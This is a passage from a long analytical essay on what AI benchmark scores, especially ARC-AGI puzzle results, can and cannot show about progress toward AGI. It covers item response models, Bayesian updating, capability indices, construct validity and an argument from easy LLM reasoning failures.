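$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the problem's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem. $a$ sets how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

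Suppose a tester has ten problems, all with $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, and each yearly model is exactly one unit more able than the last:

| Year | Ability $\theta$ | Chance of solving each problem | Average score out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 12% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 8.8 |

Even though ability grew by the same amount every year, the tester would probably record something like 0, 0, 1, 5 and 9. These scores would look like a stall after two years and a breakthrough after four. In year 6, the chance of solving a problem would reach 98%, and progress would seem to stop again.

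The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that works only within a certain range. Spreading out the difficulty of the problems widens that range but leaves fewer problems at each level, which makes the results noisier. A benchmark with only ten problems therefore cannot be precise over a wide range.

Long problems can produce a similar jump even if every step is easy. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of such tasks, because 0.9 to the 20th power is about 0.12. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82%. A tester who checked only final answers would see a 70-point improvement, even though accuracy on each step rose by only nine points.

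Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to calculate the longest task that a model can complete with probability $s$, given its reliability per step $p$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 90% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. With 99% reliability, it has the same chance on a task of 69 steps, and with 99.9%, on one of nearly 700. So a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step reliability, from 99% to 99.9%, can let a model handle tasks about ten times as long.

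The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong and that the model never corrects a mistake. Corrections can matter as much as getting steps right the first time, as Harth's interest in error detection suggests. If a model errs on 10% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors, its effective reliability is 99% per step, and it will finish 82% of 20-step tasks with no change in how often it errs.

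Sinha and colleagues also showed that the risk can change during a task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then told them word by word which numbers to look up and add to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written-out reasoning even the best of a group of small open models fell below 50% within 15 turns. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which the researchers confirmed by inserting errors into the record. Reasoning models did not have this problem. DeepSeek's R1 could carry out more than 100 steps at once and GPT-5 more than 2,100, while DeepSeek's V3, without written-out reasoning, failed at four.

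It is harder to determine whether AI agents fail at a constant rate on realistic tasks. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant rate might explain why agents do worse on longer tasks. Later analyses found that the rate seemed to fall as a task went on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual graph of success against task length cannot establish that the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

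To see why, suppose an agent has 99% reliability per step on half its tasks and 90% on the other half. At the first step, it fails 5.5% of the time on average. By step 21, it has already failed most of the harder tasks, so the failure rate among those still running is only about 2.2%. The average has more than halved, although the risk within each task hasn't changed. Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same tasks can help separate the two explanations. In one dataset, under certain assumptions, these runs were evidence against a constant or falling rate for all five leading models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

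The item model and the 20-step example show that scores can stay flat and then leap without a sudden change in the models. They don't prove that real progress was steady before the leap, because nobody observes $\theta$ directly, and one can redraw almost any rising curve as a straight line by choosing a suitable scale of ability. To find out whether a sudden change occurred, a tester needs easier problems on which the earlier models could have shown progress, or a score for the steps completed.

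### How much should a score change one's mind?

Bayes' rule shows how much such considerations should change a belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that LLMs can reach AGI, under whichever definition they prefer, before seeing the next year's benchmark scores. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

This person thinks that if the claim is true, there is a 0.5 probability that scores will stay flat this year. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.9. These two numbers are called likelihoods. After a flat year, the belief becomes

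$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.20}{0.74} \approx 27\%$$

The top line is the probability that the claim is true and the year is flat. The bottom line is the probability of a flat year, whether or not the claim is true.

If scores rise instead, the likelihood of that result is 0.5 if LLMs can reach AGI and 0.1 if they can't, and belief that they can climbs to 77%. But if companies may have trained their models on tasks similar to the benchmark's, scores could rise even if LLMs can never reach AGI, so the second likelihood might be 0.4 instead of 0.1.

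| Result | Likelihood if the claim is true | Likelihood if it is false | Belief, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat year | 0.5 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Rise | 0.5 | 0.1 | 77% |
| Rise, with lookalike training | 0.5 | 0.4 | 45% |
| Flat year, with lookalike training | 0.5 | 0.6 | 36% |

The same rise in score leads to 77% in one case and 45% in the other because the two cases assume different likelihoods, which the score does not supply. Two people who agree about every result can reasonably reach very different conclusions when they disagree about how likely those results would be if LLMs were a dead end. An argument that AGI is more likely because the score went up is incomplete without these likelihoods, which are the part that most needs defending.

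The likelihoods also have to be consistent. If lookalike training makes a rise weaker evidence for LLMs, it must also make a flat year somewhat weaker evidence against them, as the last row of the table shows. Someone who attributes every rise to such training can't also treat every flat year as strong evidence against LLMs.

The item model helps set these likelihoods. If a test is so hard that even a much better model would still score near zero, a flat year is almost certain whether or not LLMs can reach AGI. If the likelihood of a flat year is 0.95 when they can and 0.99 when they can't, observing one lowers the belief that they can only from 40% to 39%.

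Treating related results as independent also distorts the estimate. Suppose scores on two benchmarks both rise, each with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.1. If the rises are independent evidence, the belief reaches 94%, but if the second score would have risen whenever the first did, it adds nothing and the belief stays at 77%. Pairs of real benchmarks usually fall in between, so someone who updates fully on each new result will become far too confident.

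A benchmark score depends on assumptions, whether or not it is used to judge AGI. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that a simple average treats every question as equally informative, while the item model lets some questions count more than others. Two systems with the same number of correct answers can therefore receive different ability ratings under the item model, depending on which questions they got right. Both methods normally treat errors as random, but Jo and Wilson argue that LLMs violate this assumption because rewording a question or changing its format can shift their performance systematically. They want testers to state what they mean by a capability before estimating it.

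### What merging many benchmarks can fix

The obvious remedy for a small, narrow test is to combine it with others. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. The index applies the item model to whole benchmarks, so a model's expected score depends on its capability, the benchmark's difficulty and a slope.

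Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores themselves. If many models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a model that does well on it gets more credit. Epoch AI can then compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

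Combining benchmarks into one index reduces the effect of luck in any one small test. It also extends the range of ability that can be measured, because newer benchmarks can still separate the leading models once older ones are saturated. Steady progress on the index can produce a leap on a particular test. Epoch AI found that the best index score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, in data up to 1 September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML, an equally difficult benchmark where scores rise more gradually with ability. At 14 points a year, leading models would take about 11 months to do this on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

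A merged index also helps check surprising results from a single benchmark. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5's official ARC-AGI-3 score was 20 times Opus 4.8's and almost four times GPT-5.6 Sol's. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts Opus 5 at 161.6, Sol at 161.1 and Opus 4.8 at 157.7, each with a margin of error of about two or three points. So across many benchmarks, Opus 5 was probably somewhat better than Opus 4.8 and indistinguishable from Sol. This supports the view that ARC-AGI-3 exaggerated both gaps.

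Adding more tests does not remove an error that the tests share. If companies optimise for most of the popular benchmarks, the combined score will be too high, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Developers may also publish only their flattering results. Epoch AI counters this by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the index, acknowledges this limit and reports that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern. The paper also warns that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero, the data can't show how much models would have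 to improve before their scores started to rise. The index is therefore least reliable on the hard new tests that people most want to use for forecasts.

It is also unclear what the common factor in the scores represents. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* accepts that many imperfect benchmarks can give a better estimate than one, but finds that the dominant factor in one large collection of results seems mainly to reflect model size. Such a factor could predict scores well even if it had little to do with reasoning.

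A single scale works even less well when it includes people, because some tasks are trivial for humans and hard for AI. For this reason, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post that tries to include both, replaces the single scale with four separate skills. No ECI value marks the arrival of AGI, and a model could keep scoring higher by improving at what the 41 benchmarks cover while still lacking an ability that none of them tests.

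## Whether puzzle scores measure general reasoning

A larger sample makes a score more precise, but a precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Nobody can observe general reasoning directly, any more than they can observe shyness, so testers need indirect evidence that a test has construct validity. Psychologists have long collected such evidence for their own tests, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the same ideas to LLM benchmarks. Four kinds of evidence bear most directly on a puzzle test:

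- **Content validity:** the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability.
- **Convergent validity:** scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability.
- **Discriminant validity:** scores do not simply track something else, such as stored knowledge.
- **Predictive validity:** scores predict how well a system will do at something that matters outside the test.

### Do the puzzles cover enough of reasoning?

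Ten letter puzzles have poor content validity as a test of general reasoning, because solving each one only requires finding a short hidden rule. Reasoning also includes planning, weighing conflicting evidence and noticing that a question makes no sense. ARC-AGI's grid puzzles have much more varied rules, but the solver only ever applies them to another grid.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested what else models can do with a rule. Take the earlier task in which blue cells fill their rows and red cells fill their columns. Someone who understands it should also be able to:

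- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a new example;
- repair a faulty example without changing too much of it;
- look at an output grid and work out an input that would produce it.

The researchers gave these five jobs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. Newer models have since overtaken all five. On the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the models solved between 63% and 89% in the usual format, but passed all five other jobs on only 21% to 58%. The ranking also changed, as Kimi scored about ten points below MiniMax in the usual format but passed all five jobs almost twice as often. No model passed all five jobs on more than 8% of the 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote.

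Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each job would pass all five only 59% of the time. To check how much the variety of jobs mattered, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. Trying each of the five jobs once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying one job five times exposed a failure in 20.2%, so variety raised the failure rate by only 5.3 percentage points over repetition alone.

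The models' self-contradictions are more informative. Sometimes a model wrote a program that solved all of a task's examples and then got another job wrong. In 79% of these cases on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the wrong answer contradicted the model's own program, so the model had found a rule that worked on the examples but didn't follow it.

However, nobody measured how well people do at the five jobs. The team kept a new task if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right output grid, which tests only the usual format. Many people who can solve a grid puzzle could not write its rule in Python. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort. The results show that the usual format tests only a small part of what one can do with a rule, but they don't show that models understand rules less well than people do.

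### Do the scores track reasoning or something else?

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so convergent evidence is easy to find. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 tests, which found that scores on the tests were positively correlated and that there was a strong general factor. Human test scores show the same pattern, which is one reason psychologists speak of general intelligence.

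But the pattern may have a different cause in language models. In a primary school, children who read well also tend to jump further, because older children do both better. This correlation doesn't mean that jumping measures reading ability. Model size could have a similar effect to age, since larger models tend to be better at almost everything.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tries to separate model size from ability. Social scientists usually infer hidden abilities from how scores vary together, allowing for error in each test but ignoring model size. Computer scientists usually predict scores from size, or from a summary of other scores, but assume that scores have no measurement error. The thesis combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some error in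 the scores.

The thesis fits this model to a large set of public leaderboard results on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. The dominant factor that seemed to represent size disappears. The combined model also fits the data better for its complexity than the social scientists' version, and it predicts scores on tests left out of the fitting better than the computer scientists' version. But these results do not show that any of the factors is reasoning, and BIG-Bench Hard covers only part of what "reasoning" means.

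A puzzle test can also fail on discriminant validity because of how it presents the puzzles. Much of Claude Opus 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 on the Witness games came from reading a raw grid of cells better, not from finding rules. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately. For ARC-AGI-3, a tester could show the model a screen and ask it to list the objects and their positions. If the model fails, it has trouble reading the screen, and its low score on the game is weak evidence about its reasoning.

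### Do the scores predict anything else?

Predictive validity matters most for forecasting, and it is the hardest kind of validity to establish. A tester needs a puzzle score and a result on some outside task for each of many models, because one model's results, however impressive, cannot show whether the two rise together.

Good convergent evidence doesn't guarantee good predictions. Reynolds describes a study by Jung and colleagues (2026) that gave language models psychological questionnaires written for people. The answers correlated as psychological theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the questionnaires did not correctly rank the models by their behavior in matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, models with higher questionnaire scores tended to show less of the bias in the tasks.

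In at least one conspicuous case, an ARC-AGI-3 score was a very poor guide to a model's mathematical ability. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, but it scored only 7.8% on the benchmark's games when run in a harness that discarded its private reasoning.

Relationships between scores can also change as models do. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer (2026) of four benchmarks. In 2023 and 2024, a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variation in models' scores. After reasoning models arrived, it accounted for 64%. Four benchmarks are too few to identify the new dimension, but the change suggests that what puzzle scores predict for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

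### How often benchmark builders check

Few benchmark builders collect much of this evidence. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced a benchmark, drawn from 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed the pool to 522, and 29 experts then made the final selection and answered a standard list of questions about each article.

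| Finding | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, which is a particular problem for "reasoning", the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. The percentages are rough because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies and nonprofits released outside these conferences.

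The reviewers examine GSM8K as an example, the set of school mathematics problems that Apple's researchers later varied. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics. Its creators also present it as a test of reasoning, but the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic too. The reviewers want to know how much each skill contributes before anyone treats a score as a measure of logical reasoning.

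ARC-AGI is better than most of the reviewed benchmarks in some ways. It is based on an explicit definition of intelligence, includes hidden tasks and, in its later versions, has been tested extensively on people. These are good reasons to trust it as a test of learning unfamiliar puzzles, but they don't establish what else a model with a high score can do.

### Why two good inferences can fail together

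People who use a puzzle score to predict AGI usually argue that a model that solves puzzles reasons well, and that a model that reasons well can do what a researcher does. Reynolds's basic point was that good evidence for each step is not necessarily good evidence for the whole argument. A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be, even when the studies supporting the two steps are correct and cover the same models.

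Suppose half of 200 models score high on puzzles and half score low. In one study, 80 of the 100 high scorers pass a test of longer reasoning problems, compared with 20 of the 100 low scorers. In another, 50 of the 100 models that passed the reasoning test can produce useful research, compared with 10 of the 100 that failed. Combining these rates gives high scorers a 42% chance of producing useful research (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) and low scorers an 18% chance.

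Now suppose that many of the high scorers passed the reasoning test because they had practised on puzzles that resemble it. Of the models that passed, 32 of the 80 high scorers and 18 of the 20 low scorers can produce useful research. The total is still 50, so the result of the research study is the same as before. If 10% of the models that failed the reasoning test can produce useful research, whatever their puzzle score, the true rates are 34% for high scorers and 26% for low scorers. The high scorers' advantage is then eight points instead of the expected 24.

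Reynolds gives the general formula. Let $B$ be the puzzle score, $D$ the result on the reasoning test and $Z$ success at research:

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D=d,\, B)\; P(D=d \mid B)$$

The mistaken calculation replaced $P(Z \mid D, B)$ with $P(Z \mid D)$. This is valid only if a model's puzzle score adds no information about research once its result on the reasoning test is known. Practice on similar puzzles would likely break this condition.

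In practice, the two studies would rarely fit together even this well. Reynolds has evaluators compare five things wherever one study is meant to take over from another: the system, the tasks, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For example, they might compare GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a hypothetical study of AI in a laboratory. The first system is a model with its developer's memory features, and the second might be a model with code tools and a human supervisor. The games take people minutes and have a definite end, while research takes months and may not. The foundation counts moves, while success in a laboratory depends on results that hold up. The model may also have changed between the two studies. Evaluators need separate evidence about each difference before they can combine the results.

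"General reasoning" is an interpretation of the puzzle results, with no tasks, conditions or outcomes of its own, so it cannot by itself link those results to research performance. A tester has to choose an observable sign of general reasoning, such as success at learning several unrelated kinds of task, and show that it predicts research performance.

The step to AGI then depends on the definition. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is only a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total.

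Requiring complete evidence for every step would rule out most forecasts, since nobody has studied the systems of 2030. Forecasters can still use an incomplete chain of evidence if they widen their uncertainty at each untested step, rather than predicting a date for AGI with the precision of a benchmark score.

If a model already exists, testing it directly on the task of interest is simpler than inferring its ability from puzzle scores. For example, researchers can give it research to do, and its puzzle score then matters much less. Reynolds calls this replacement and considers it often preferable to a chain of inferences. Forecasters keep returning to puzzle scores because they can't directly test models that nobody has built.

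### What narrow puzzle solvers show

If a system that can only solve grid puzzles matches a general model's score, that score does not require general reasoning. Deep Blue provided this kind of evidence about chess, and small special-purpose systems now provide it about ARC-AGI.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. AlexNot repeatedly alters and selects candidate programs to find a short one that reproduces a task's examples. It uses pattern detectors based on core knowledge to help choose which programs to try. In the blue and red task, it would prefer "fill each blue cell's row and each red cell's column" to a list of every coloured cell, because the rule is far shorter.

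AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set, equivalent to 16 of the 120 tasks, and cost $0.000035 per task. It scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard when combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition. Case and Danger take this as a sign that the two approaches work better together. But Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, got an average of 28.96% from NVARC's released model alone, and found that repeated runs of an identical set-up typically differed from their average by about two points, so some of the improvement may be luck.

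Small neural networks do better, though none of those below could write an essay or book a flight. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC Prize, which, despite its name, uses the hidden semi-private tasks. *ARCANA* (2026) reports 32.5% for a 48-million-parameter system under the competition's limits. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that a 150-million-parameter model trained on ARC-style data scored 29.5% on the public tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% at its low-effort setting and cost about 11 times as much, even after a large price cut.

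The top score on ARC-AGI-2's private set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, achieved by Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model. Three other teams also passed 85% in 2026. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), describes a system that ran without internet access and used open-source AI. That may well include a general language model, so it would be a mistake to count the result as a victory for narrow systems.

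Nguyen and Trinh make the clearest comparison between narrow and general systems, because they ran both under the competition's rules. A solver gets four modest graphics processors and at most twelve hours for 240 hidden tasks, with two attempts at each test grid. The general models came out ahead:

| System | Type | ARC-AGI-2 task set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Program search without a neural network | Public | 13.33% |
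| NVARC, as tuned by Nguyen and Trinh | Language model retrained on grid puzzles | Semi-private | 33.06% |
| 76-million-parameter model | Trained from scratch | Semi-private | 35.69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General reasoning model | Semi-private | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | General reasoning model | Semi-private | 56.67% |
| Fields Model | Competition winner using open-source AI | Private | 91.25% |

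#### What a general model's score still means

If a tiny puzzle solver can match a general model's 35%, it is unclear what the general model's score means. One reply is that a puzzle score can be good evidence about a general model even though it means little for a system built to solve puzzles. Long division is a reasonable test of pupils, even though a pocket calculator beats any of them at it, because we know that pupils don't have calculators in their heads.

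This reply is correct if the general model did not develop its own puzzle solver during training. A model trained on millions of grid puzzles may have developed one, and companies seldom disclose whether their models were trained this way.

A better reply is to use the best narrow system's score as a baseline. Small puzzle-trained systems have so far scored at most about 36% on ARC-AGI-2's hidden tasks, so a general model's score below that level is weak evidence of general reasoning. A score well above it is harder to attribute to tricks that work only on grids. Nguyen and Trinh also found that training on extra puzzles doesn't always help. They generated 95,993 new puzzles from 12,000 rules, but no version of their narrow model trained on synthetic puzzles beat the version trained on real tasks.

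The general models also had help specific to this type of puzzle. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because of a procedure in which it wrote a program after each answer and checked it against the examples. But the ARC Prize Foundation had measured the ordinary model at about 42% with no twelve-hour limit, so the procedure mainly made up for limited computing time. Even without the procedure, the general model was ahead of the narrow ones.

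The best score from a narrow system will rise as people build better ones, so testers should publish it next to the human score and keep it up to date. If a tiny puzzle solver reached 90% next year, a score of 60% would be much weaker evidence of general reasoning than it seems now.

#### Cheap solutions and hidden knowledge

Defenders of puzzle tests sometimes appeal to cost. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, on the grounds that an intelligent system should solve problems efficiently. Costs vary widely. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks at $38.99 per task. That is about a million times AlexNot's cost per task on the public tasks.

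However, Chollet's definition of efficiency differs from running cost. His formula also counts the knowledge a system starts with, and Case and Danger built much of AlexNot's knowledge in by hand. A system's electricity bill can be low because its programmers did the difficult reasoning beforehand.

Unizen AI, a Swedish company, took task-specific engineering to an extreme on ASI-Bench, a set of 60 scientific research tasks. It reported in November 2026 that its software scored 79.86 out of 100. In the benchmark's original paper, the best of 18 AI systems scored 51.60 when given only the objective and the data. Unizen AI's software ran on a laptop for about 20 cents and used no language model to solve the tasks. But the company had built separate mathematical models for each task, and it tested them on the benchmark's public version. The result is unofficial. If it is right, it reflects the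 skill of the company's engineers and is almost no evidence of whether the software could handle new tasks.

Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI as a test for a bare minimum of fluid intelligence, and compare the original version to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits used as an early test of machine vision. A system that couldn't read the digits clearly had a long way to go, but being able to read them didn't mean that a computer could see as people do. On this view, passing ARC-AGI removes one reason to doubt that a model reasons generally, but is only weak evidence that it does.

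### Two broader ways to measure ability

One type of puzzle can't represent all of reasoning, so some researchers measure many abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues' 100-point scale, for example, has much better content validity than a puzzle test, and its ten separate scores show where a model is weak.

The total is harder to interpret. Reynolds asks whether the points in any such index are commensurable, meaning that a point in one domain represents the same amount of ability as a point in another. Nobody has shown this for mathematics and vision, so the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 has no fixed meaning. Reynolds also asks whether strength in one domain should make up for weakness in another. A system unable to form long-term memories could still score 90, which sounds close to AGI, but it could not learn a job over several months. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem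 in identifying AGI by requiring all 100 points, but it affects every lower score.

The list of abilities also comes from studies of people, and abilities may not group in the same way in artificial systems. In Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, the general factor was clear, but the four narrower factors beneath it had no obvious interpretation. A human list can still be a good checklist of what to test, but it is a less reliable guide to which abilities will improve together.

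Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues start from the tasks instead. Their method, ADeLe, published in *Nature* in 2026, has 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. A language model rates each task on every scale from 0 upwards, using written descriptions of each level. The letter puzzle would rate fairly high on abstraction and close to zero on scientific knowledge. One scale measures how unusual a task is, which roughly indicates how likely a model is to have seen something similar.

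The researchers rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on several scales of demand and tested 15 language models on them. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly, and were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. These predictions were more accurate than those made directly from the text of the questions, especially on benchmarks left out of the data used to train the predictors.

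The ratings can also reveal poor discriminant validity. If the questions in a "reasoning" benchmark rate high on specialist knowledge, a model may fail them because it lacks that knowledge. Bean and colleagues suggest rating GSM8K's problems to see how much they depend on reading comprehension and how much on logic.

ADeLe's 88% accuracy at predicting whether a model will answer correctly is less impressive if the model gets most questions right anyway, because always predicting success would also do well. The researchers chose the scales and a language model supplied the ratings, so a demand that both overlooked would not appear in any profile. The questions were also short and written out in full, whereas the demands of a game without instructions are hard to rate until someone has worked out the rules.

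Even so, ADeLe comes closer to linking puzzle scores to other work, because it tested its predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues' total describes how much of the human range a model covers but does not predict success on any particular task. A forecaster could rate the tasks in a researcher's job on ADeLe's scales and predict which ones a model can do. Checking those predictions would require results from several models on the job itself.

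## What low and flat scores were taken to show, and what followed

Most forecasters have had no such results. Until about 2025, they had a steady supply of simple problems that LLMs got wrong, and many people concluded from these that LLMs would not lead to AGI. Models have since solved most of those problems, so we can now check that reasoning.

### An argument from easy failures

In April 2025 Kaj Sotala, a writer on LessWrong, argued for that conclusion in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. He collected tasks that leading models failed, many of which a schoolchild could do. He was sure that a little training would fix every one of these failures. But developers had already trained the models on an enormous amount of similar material, and that training had not carried over to these tasks. He argued that if so much training doesn't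 generalise to such easy tasks, these systems will also fail at the novel problems that an AGI has to handle.

His first example is a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three gaps. A piece can move one square up, down, left or right into a gap, and the task is to reach the target in as few moves as possible.

| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, gap | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | gap, Sun, gap |
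| Bottom | gap, Flower, gap | Leaf, gap, Bell |

The answer is 15 moves. Sun, Snake and Star each start two squares from their targets, and Leaf, Bell and Flower each start three away, so any solution needs at least 15 moves. An online solver found a 15-move solution.

Sotala tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, all now long out of date. Claude wrote that it had checked its solution several times, but its seventh move made the Snake piece collide with the Flower piece, and pieces vanished from its diagrams and reappeared. The other four models each moved a piece diagonally. GPT-4.5 presented a 30-move solution as the shortest possible.

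He then changed the order of his questions, first describing this type of puzzle in general terms and asking how to find the shortest solution. Claude named a suitable algorithm. When he gave it the same starting and target positions as before, it wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move answer, using a method it had been capable of using all along but had not used before.

Sotala saw the same weakness elsewhere. When he told models to ask exactly one question at a time while coaching someone, they kept asking several. In a story about two federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, Claude suggested the agents pose as health inspectors, although they had the legal authority to walk in. Sotala thought the model had applied a stock pattern, the undercover agent, without checking whether it made sense. He borrowed his explanation from Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, who holds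 that LLMs find the most similar problem they know and fill in the details, whereas people can build a model of the problem in front of them.

Sotala therefore predicted that models would keep getting better scores in mathematics, programming and logic, where developers can generate and check examples automatically. Sotala also expected them to produce few novel results, and to generalise poorly outside those fields.

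### Can failure count if success doesn't?

Sotala added that if someone later reported an LLM succeeding at every task in the post, this would "not update my position at all". That seems to shield the position from contrary evidence. Under Bayes' rule, if failing a test would lower one's belief in something, passing it must raise that belief at least a little.

A pass and a failure need not change someone's belief by the same amount. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that LLMs can reach AGI. They expect models to pass an easy, unfamiliar puzzle 90% of the time if LLMs can reach AGI and 50% of the time if they can't. A failure then lowers their belief to 12%, while a pass raises it only to 55%. Failing an easy test often changes a belief more than passing it does, because a pass is unsurprising.

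Sotala argued that later passes should not change beliefs even slightly, because he was publishing the tasks. Once companies can train on a task, a pass is about equally likely whether or not LLMs generalise well, so it is no longer evidence either way. The earlier failures still count as evidence because they happened before anyone could train on the post. Treating the failures and later passes differently is therefore sound, provided companies can train on the tasks.

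But the condition didn't hold for the sliding puzzle. Commenters reported that OpenAI's o1, released the year before, solved it by writing a program that tries every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on. o3 did the same, and o4-mini-high found a 15-move answer at the first attempt on the day of its release. None of these models could have learned the puzzle from Sotala's post, so their success was ordinary evidence. It was also relevant, because o1 and o3 found the right method without a hint, which the models in the post had failed to do.

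Sotala collected failures he noticed during heavy use of the models and added other people's examples, including Harth's ten problems. Because he didn't sample tasks at random, his collection doesn't show how common such failures are. If a model fails one easy request in 200, someone who makes 1,000 requests will see about five baffling failures, even if the model generalises very well. One commenter compared the failures to optical illusions, which fool people with good eyesight. Sotala replied that the failures seemed to him to be at the core of how LLMs reason, but admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this intuition, which came from long use.

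The argument becomes impossible to refute when it moves from a list of tasks to whatever models fail at next. Eggsyntax warned Sotala that a great many past predictions about the limits of LLMs had turned out wrong. Sotala answered that he was not predicting failure at any particular task, but expected models to keep showing puzzling deficiencies in other important tasks that nobody had trained them on. Every system and every person has some deficiencies, so the claim can be refuted only if someone specifies beforehand which tasks are important and how many failures would be too few to support it.

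Sotala named some things that would change his mind, including a return to the rate at which larger models had once improved at generalising, which he thought had stalled with GPT-4.5. He was at first 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. A commenter then argued that developers could make models' written-out reasoning about 20 times longer. Sotala tried to imagine how a reasoning model might avoid the failures he had described, and realised that it could catch most of them by repeatedly checking its answer for anything strange or contradictory. He lowered his confidence to 30% at most. He still expected AGI to need a few more breakthroughs, partly because it would require abilities outside code, games and mathematics.

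### The record of ARC-AGI scores

The three ARC-AGI benchmarks provide the best dated record of LLMs failing hidden problems and then solving them. The table's ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the Standard harness.

| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% |
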